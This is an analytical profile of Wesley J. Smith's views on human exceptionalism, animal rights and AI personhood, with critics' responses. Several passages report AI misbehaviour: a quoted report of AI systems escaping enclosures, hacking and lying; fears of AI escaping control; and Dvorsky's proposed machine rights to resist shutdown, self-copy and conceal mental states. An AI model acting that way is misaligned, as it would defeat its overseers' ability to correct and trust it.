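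Philosophers had already debated this reply. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, called it the "nature-of-the-kind argument" and rejected it in favor of "moral individualism," the view that a being's own characteristics determine how others should treat it. The President's Council chapter supports Smith's position, basing full moral worth on a nature that humans have at every stage and in every condition.

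The reply covers everyone Smith wants to protect, but it lacks a reason why the kind should matter more than the individual. If one chimpanzee somehow learned to reason and keep promises, the same rule would still give it only the standing of a chimpanzee.

Smith has a more practical argument that avoids this problem. Without human exceptionalism, he told Salvo, "you are letting those in power decide who has value." Someone would have to decide which capacities count and how much of them is enough, and the people who decide are unlikely to choose a standard that excludes themselves. This is a good reason for a firm rule that all human beings have equal rights, even for someone who doubts that humans have a special essence, but it is no reason to deny animals stronger protection.

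### Is the argument secular?

Smith insists that his case for human exceptionalism is secular. After the *National Review* writer John Derbyshire accused him of giving humans a special place because God chose them, he replied that "my position is entirely secularly based." He wrote in his 2012 essay that an appeal to the image of God fails as soon as the listener says, "So what? I don't believe in God." He joined the Eastern Orthodox Church in 2007, but says that his work against assisted suicide led him to his faith and not the other way round.

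In *Human Exceptionalism Without God*, published in First Things, Smith quoted a friendly objection from W. Ross Blackburn, an Anglican priest. Blackburn thought that Smith's argument rests on a metaphysical premise "which cannot be proven," and that Smith therefore argues religiously whether or not he mentions God. Blackburn was right about the premise, but that doesn't make the argument religious, because every theory of moral worth, including Singer's, has to start from a premise it can't prove.

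### What reviewers made of the animal rights book

*A Rat Is a Pig* drew sharp criticism. John Sorenson, a sociologist writing in *The Brock Review* in 2011, called it a "misleading, bad-faith compendium of anti-animal rights propaganda" built on the single idea of human exceptionalism. He objected that Smith defended factory farming without mentioning its environmental damage, such as deforestation and the loss of habitats and species. In *Review of Wesley J. Smith's A Rat is a Pig* (2011), the philosopher Angus Taylor judged that Smith had "little familiarity" with the large literature on the moral status of animals.

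Kazez gave examples that support Taylor. Smith calls Singer the first utilitarian to give animals moral status, but Singer's *Animal Liberation* discusses earlier utilitarians who did so and quotes Jeremy Bentham's "Can they suffer?" Smith also writes that Singer gives humans no greater value than animals. Singer in fact says that self-awareness and hopes for the future affect how wrong it is to kill, but not how wrong it is to cause pain.

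She found a similar problem with Smith's evidence. He reassures readers that laboratories no longer identify corrosive substances with the Draize test, which puts chemicals into rabbits' eyes. But he leaves out that activists had protested against the test since the 1970s and that their campaign led to the alternatives. He also praises Temple Grandin's improvements to slaughterhouses but leaves out PETA's protests against McDonald's, which led the company to bring her in.

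David Michael was milder in The New Republic's *Animal Spirits*. He thought the book worked best as an exposé of violence, such as arson at laboratories and threats against researchers' families. But he complained that Smith defended the meat industry with material from industry-funded groups such as the Center for Consumer Freedom. Surprisingly for the co-author of *No Contest*, Smith has said that he wanted to give people in these industries, which include large companies, "a forum to express their usually drowned-out perspectives."

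Some of the criticism came from his own side. Matthew Scully, a conservative who writes in defense of animals, attacked the book in *National Review*, and Smith accused him of "mendacity." A writer at Catholic Moral Theology thought that Smith "gets a lot right" about euthanasia but found his focus on human exceptionalism odd, perhaps an obsession. A reader can accept what Smith says about assisted suicide without accepting the doctrine he later built around it.

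### The Discovery Institute and intelligent design

Smith was a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute by February 2005, when he called himself a "proud" one in First Things' *Some Truth on Intelligent Design* (2005). The institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that complex biological structures could not have evolved without an intelligent designer. Yulsman (2005), in *Finding God in Science*, called the institute's Center for Science and Culture the idea's most notable home.

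Smith wrote the 2005 post because opponents in debates kept telling him that he worked for a "creationist" think tank. He answered that intelligent design was not his field and that he took no part in the work on it. But he called it science, said it deserved respectful debate, and suggested that it might be as plausible as the view that life is an accident. In December 2005, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that intelligent design is not science.

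Smith's own doctrine does not depend on it. In his first reply to Derbyshire, *Derbyshire and Darwin*, he accepted that humans are mammals with an "apparently, evolving genome." He objects to the conclusion that this makes us nothing special.

The Center on Human Exceptionalism seems to date from about 2011. In early 2010, Catholic World Report still gave Smith's title as Senior Fellow in Human Rights and Bioethics. By the summer of 2012, the Center had a monthly newsletter, which Smith edited, and the website RationalWiki had already cited the Center in labeling human exceptionalism "creationism." Smith called himself the Center's co-director in *Introducing The Human Exceptionalist*, his announcement of the newsletter in First Things.

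He became chair later. The Discovery Institute still called him a senior fellow in a January 2020 press release. Maffucci, in *Humanize*, called him chair a few months after he launched a podcast in August of 2020 or 2021.

The Center's main work is publishing. In February 2020 Smith opened its website, Humanize, to publish news and opinion on threats to human dignity. Its podcast has the same name. Early guests included Terri Schiavo's brother, Bobby Schindler, and Gary Francione, a law professor who wants to end all ownership of animals and whose views Smith had attacked in his book. The podcast was still running in 2026, and its subjects had widened to include a Finnish politician's conviction for hate speech.

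### Awards, and the word "bioethicist"

Smith's biographies say that *National Journal*, a Washington political magazine, honored him in May 2004, but they give different reasons. His Public Discourse biography lists him among the nation's premier experts in "bioengineering," while his Humanize biography lists him among its premier "public intellectuals on bioethics." The second description fits his work much better. *Culture of Death* won Best Health Book at the 2001 Independent Publisher Book Awards, and in 2008 the Human Life Foundation, which publishes the *Human Life Review*, named Smith a Great Defender of Life.

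Smith trained as a lawyer, and his biographies list no university post. Some writers call him a bioethicist, which fits only in the loose sense of someone who writes about bioethics. Smith himself mostly uses the word for the people he opposes.

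## How did he come to write about transhumanism and AI?

Smith came to AI through transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human life and abilities, in some versions until people become "posthuman." Some transhumanists also support AI personhood, the proposal that an AI system could count as a moral or legal person and hold rights. Smith thought most transhumanist predictions were fantasy, but he wrote about the movement because its supporters defined a person in a way he had already opposed in medicine.

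### The Stanford conference

In May 2006 Smith attended a three-day symposium at Stanford Law School called "Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights." *The Catman Cometh*, his report on the symposium, ran in The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, as his First Things blog confirms. It is now on the Washington Examiner's website. He may have written about transhumanism before, but this report clearly explains what worried him.

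Much of the report is comic. Dennis Avner, the Catman, had tattooed his face, sharpened his teeth and got whisker implants to look like a cat. George Dvorsky, an editor of a transhumanist journal, told the conference that people have a duty to "uplift" animals to human intelligence. Aubrey de Grey, who was working on a cure for aging, compared withholding money from such research to "killing with a time bomb in a car."

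Smith took the talks about rights more seriously. James Hughes, a professor of health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, wanted society to give up "human racism," his name for what Smith calls human exceptionalism. Hughes would give rights to every self-aware being, including machines. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and cofounder of the World Transhumanist Association, objected to discrimination based on "substrate," the material a being is made of. According to Smith, Bostrom considered such discrimination as odious as racism.

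Hughes's test was personhood theory, which Smith knew from bioethics. Writing for the Center for Bioethics and Culture that November, Smith noted that the theory would give equal rights to smart robots and intelligent computers, "assuming they ever exist." The patients and infants he was already defending stood to lose under it. Smith thought humanity would "almost surely never" become posthuman but could easily stop believing in the sanctity of life.

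He also saw signs that the government was interested. A 2002 report from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department recommended spending billions on technologies that transhumanists wanted. The National Institutes of Health had just given a law school in Cleveland $773,000 to study ethical rules for research on genetic enhancement. The grant is weak evidence, since a government may fund such a study because it is worried about the technology.

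### Would machines ever be intelligent?

In June 2007 Smith wrote in a First Things post, *Artificial Intelligence is Lost in the Woods*, that he had "profound doubt" that any machine would ever be truly intelligent, by which he meant conscious. He took the title and much of the argument from an article by David Gelernter, a professor who thought that conscious software was "a near impossibility" but that unconscious machine intelligence might be feasible.

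Gelernter compared an unconscious machine to someone reading from cue cards. If asked about roses, the machine could report that a fine one was in front of it, but it would have no sensation of color or scent. Smith concluded that such a machine would be "a very valuable piece of property—nothing more." He suggested dropping the AI argument against human exceptionalism.

Because Smith equated intelligence with consciousness, no feat by a computer can refute him outright, since Gelernter's cue-card machine might perform the same feat without being conscious. Smith also doubted that the technology would arrive at all, and in a later National Review note he was still writing "should artificial intelligence (AI) ever be invented." In 2026 hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, according to Scientific American, and Smith has written about a family of viruses that scientists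 created with an AI model. Machines are now intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word, and anyone who relied on his doubt in that sense was misled. Whether any of them is conscious is still an open question.

### The exchange with Singer and Sagan

In December 2009 Peter Singer and Agata Sagan, a Polish researcher, published a column in The Guardian called "When Robots Have Feelings." They asked what people would owe robots that became complex enough to feel. They argued that if a robot had humanlike capacities that "might incidentally give rise to consciousness," there would be good reason to think it really was conscious.

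Smith replied on his blog with *Robots Will Never be People and Should Never Have Rights*. He wrote that the robots Singer and Sagan imagined would only be computers with very sophisticated software. Like a toaster, they could be damaged but not harmed. People are alive, have free will and are moral by nature, whereas a robot's morality would come from its program.

Singer and Sagan answered in the summer of 2010 in Free Inquiry, a humanist magazine. "Never? How could Smith know that?" they asked. They complained that he had not said what distinguishes living things from nonliving ones, and they suspected that he was relying on a religious belief in the soul. If life arose by chance and then developed through evolution, they saw no reason why a machine could never be conscious.

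In *Singer Versus Smith on "Robot Rights" and Human Exceptionalism*, Smith said that he had never brought up religion and thought it irrelevant. He also claimed that evolution supported his side, because robots would not evolve. People would build them, probably to mimic consciousness, so he argued that any apparent awareness or free will would be "merely a direct result of programming" and machine consciousness would be "a fiction."

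This doesn't explain how he could know. An artificial heart imitates a natural one and still pumps blood, so the intention to imitate something doesn't settle whether the result is real. The point about programming is also out of date. Developers now train AI systems on huge numbers of examples instead of writing out each behavior, and the results often surprise them. In his column on the viruses, Smith quoted a Wall Street Journal report that AI systems had been "breaking out of their enclosures, hacking other companies, lying to people," behavior that anyone is unlikely to have programmed on purpose.

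But Singer and Sagan's evidence would be hard to apply to today's chatbots. These systems learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so they would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any.

### The being-alive test

Smith returned to the subject in a longer First Things essay, *AI Machines: Things Not Persons*, after the surgeon and researcher Hutan Ashrafian called in *Nature* for a charter to protect AI, equivalent to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Smith quoted the physician William Hurlbut, who had told him that human consciousness is "grounded in our full embodiment" and more than computation. Smith also wrote that even if people disagree about whether humans have souls, a manufactured machine surely would not. This argument was odd, because he had earlier told Singer that religion was irrelevant, but the rest of the essay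 doesn't depend on it.

In 2017 the film *Blade Runner 2049* prompted him to turn one of these points into a test, which he jokingly named the "Smith Protocol." In *Being Alive is the First Requirement for Moral Value*, he proposed asking whether a thing is alive before asking anything else about its moral worth. An elephant passes, and people can discuss how much its interests count. The most sophisticated AI machine fails at once and "would not get as far as a blade of grass." People could wreck or vandalize it, but not hurt, torture or kill it.

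The film's replicants are manufactured people with false memories. They pass because they are living organisms, and Smith would give them the same moral worth as other humans. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, fails. Accepting replicants weakens Smith's earlier reply to Singer and Sagan, because replicants are designed too. He can't then hold a robot's origin against it, so his case has to rest on robots not being alive.

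In *AI Machines*, Smith excluded even machines built with human cells, because they would never be "integrated biological beings." He gave Dvorsky a similar answer about machines made from bacteria.

Smith starts with life because he thinks scientists can check for it objectively, except perhaps in borderline cases such as viruses. When the test is emotion or selfhood, people are tempted to see minds in whatever they have built to look human. He has a point. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that no empirical test can by itself settle whether an AI is conscious, because someone always has to interpret the result. But the fact that life is easy to check for doesn't show that it is the property that matters.

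The best objection to the test is that life seems to matter morally because many living things can feel. Grass is alive, but mowing it doesn't wrong it. An elephant can suffer, and Smith mentions pain when he explains why people have duties to animals. If a machine could suffer, tormenting it would be bad for the machine, and it would be strange to excuse this because the machine has no metabolism.

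Smith can reply that only living things can feel, a scientific claim with serious defenders. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and questions whether computation is enough. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Smith quoted as an opponent in 2017, writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that many leading experts see a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term, while others, including Seth, think it is far off if it is possible at all. Schwitzgebel doubts that the first group has overlooked some obvious argument.

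AI's progress does not refute the being-alive test, since a machine could outperform people at everything and still not be alive. Refuting the test would require showing that a lifeless thing can feel, and good performance alone doesn't show that.

Smith's second argument, in *AI Machines*, was that if machines count as persons, human value "would cease to be seen as intrinsic or unique." He pointed out that some of the thinkers who want to count machines as persons also want to exclude some humans.

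Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, agrees that such fears are justified and traces them to the usual practice of basing an AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics. He would base those entitlements on the machine's group, or "quasi species." Smith similarly holds that humans have worth as members of a kind. Even a test of self-awareness need not exclude anyone, because a law could grant rights to any being that is either self-aware or human. Smith's warning applies best to Hughes, who wanted personhood to replace humanity as the basis of rights.

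### The disputes with Zoltan Istvan

Smith has argued repeatedly with the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president in 2016. Smith recalled that Istvan promised to defeat death and toured the country in a bus made to look like a coffin. In a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, *Becoming Transhuman*, Istvan wrote that some experts thought Sophia, a humanoid robot, could be as smart as people in 10 or 20 years. She might then demand rights that governments were unwilling to grant.

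In *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs*, an article in The American Spectator, Smith examined what such rights would involve. The Transhumanist Party had adopted a bill of rights for all "sentient entities," including "digital intelligences" and animals enhanced to think. Smith read it as a lawyer would, and argued that an equal right to life might make it illegal to unplug a self-aware computer. The bill would also give every such entity universal health care and a basic income, which he thought would bankrupt society.

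Smith and Istvan disagreed most sharply about ethics. Istvan had written in the online magazine Merion West that "morality is defined by the amount of time one has to live" and that the pursuit of longer life could justify stealing property or even starting wars. Smith answered in the same magazine in September 2024. *Should We Worry About Where Transhumanism Is Heading?* (2024), an article on the Discovery Institute's AI news site, Mind Matters, quotes passages in which he said "I know and like Istvan" but called transhumanism an immoral belief system in which all that finally matters is "me" staying alive. That is a fair criticism of what Istvan wrote, but it doesn't fit every transhumanist, since someone who wants to cure aging for everybody need not be selfish.

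In late 2025 Istvan argued in Newsweek that humans should give robots rights so that robots might one day show humans mercy. Smith (2025), in *Robots Should Not Have "Rights"*, objected to Istvan's mention of women's suffrage and racial injustice. He wrote that those denials of rights were wrong "because inherent equals were treated as if they were unequal."

This deals with the historical comparison but not with the appeal to self-interest, which doesn't require robots to be anyone's equals. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a scholarly version of that appeal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They expect AI systems whose goals differ from ours to compete with people, perhaps to the point of catastrophic violence, and they look to legal rights for AI to protect humans. Countries sign treaties with enemies they despise, so even someone who thinks machines have no moral worth has to ask whether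 granting them rights would make people safer.

### Claude, the pope and Singer again

By 2026 Smith was writing about products that people used every day. One column, "AI 'Claude' Can Never Be a Person," criticized Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for discussing its moral status with religious leaders. Smith quoted a New York Times report in which a rabbi at one of the meetings realized that Anthropic's staff were "relating to it like a conscious being." It seemed to Smith that the company intended to convince the public that programs are or can become persons. Scientific American quoted a participant who remembered the staff sounding less sure of themselves and saying, "These questions have become too big for us."

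Smith had long resisted such talk. In a November 2022 interview, *Computers Are Not Persons Because Computing Is Not Thinking*, he said of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that "she's not a she." In 2026 he applauded three academics who had published "Three Reasons Why AI Is Not Conscious and Perhaps Never Will Be" in *Nature*, though they were more cautious than Smith, who says AI will never be conscious.

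In June, Singer gave Smith another occasion to write about AI. In *Beyond Anthropos*, Singer responded to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's new encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He welcomed its warnings about work but thought its ethics too centered on humans. If AI ever became conscious, he wrote, such an ethics would prove inadequate, as an ethics built around one nation or race had. He wanted ethics to cover every sentient being, "biological or possibly artificial." He also complained that the encyclical never mentioned the animals in factory farms that use AI.

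In *Peter Singer Criticizes Pope Leo's Encyclical for Embracing Human Exceptionalism* (2026), Smith replied that discrimination is wrong when it treats equals as unequal, and that humans and machines are not equals. He wrote that AI systems "will never be alive" and cannot feel, "since feeling requires a body," and that people owe them no more than they owe a hammer. He conceded that if Thomas Aquinas denied all duties to animals, as Singer said, Aquinas was wrong.

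Smith doesn't think animals are our equals, yet he thinks we owe them humane care because they are alive and can feel. So he can't conclude that we would owe nothing to a conscious machine just because it wasn't our equal. His answer to Singer depends on the claim that no machine will ever be conscious, but Singer had only asked what should follow if one were.

AI remains one of many subjects Smith writes about. In the same months he wrote about euthanasia, a lawsuit to have elephants declared persons, and a Quebec town that had granted rights to trees.

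### State laws, and the question of control

Several American states, including Idaho and Utah, have barred AI personhood by law. An item filed under Smith's name at Mind Matters welcomed Utah as the fourth state, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho, to restrict rights to humans, but it was about rights for nature. There is no evidence that Smith helped draft or pass any of these laws. Denying personhood to AI does not settle who is responsible when it causes harm. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* recommends ordinary product liability where AI is a tool that people administer, and suggests that cases about animals may offer precedents for more autonomous systems.

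Smith has written much less about whether people can keep powerful AI under control. An early First Things post that appears to be his, *Ethical Guidelines to Protect Robots From Abuse*, argued against building robots that might demand rights ("Don't construct them!").

In a 2022 podcast, which Mind Matters excerpted in *Why Giving "Human Rights" to AI Is a Bad Idea*, Smith said that AI is a tool and that he had no objection to machines that operate on patients better than surgeons do. When the host asked what would happen if an AI got out of control, Smith noted that Bostrom worried about this too. "Nothing's inevitable unless we allow it to happen," Smith said, but people who hand their most important decisions to machines are "looking for trouble." He also thought that AI systems that programmed themselves would still be limited by what humans had put in.

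On his podcast, Smith hosted a debate between Istvan and the engineer Robert J. Marks about the promise and threat of AI. According to Mind Matters' summary, Istvan feared that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, while Marks worried about unintended consequences and malicious use. Smith's 2026 column on AI-made viruses is closer to Marks's position. The viruses infect only bacteria, but Smith asked about "the next ones scientists manufacture" and compared the work to gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities.

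Smith gave these warnings but does not seem to have published a sustained account of how developers should test, restrain or shut down a dangerous system. His opponent Dvorsky had proposed that conscious machines should have the right not to be shut down, to copy themselves and to conceal their mental states. In *Transhumanism: Now It's "Machine Rights?"*, Smith joked about whether the machines would vote in person or over the Internet and replied that they would be inanimate objects, but he did not mention that people could hardly control a machine with those rights.

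In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make loss of control one of their main arguments against AI personhood. They think current systems are probably not conscious but don't rule out artificial consciousness, and they argue that even a conscious AI of today's kind would not have the right sort of consciousness for personhood. Their case, unlike Smith's, would therefore still hold if a lifeless machine turned out to be able to feel.
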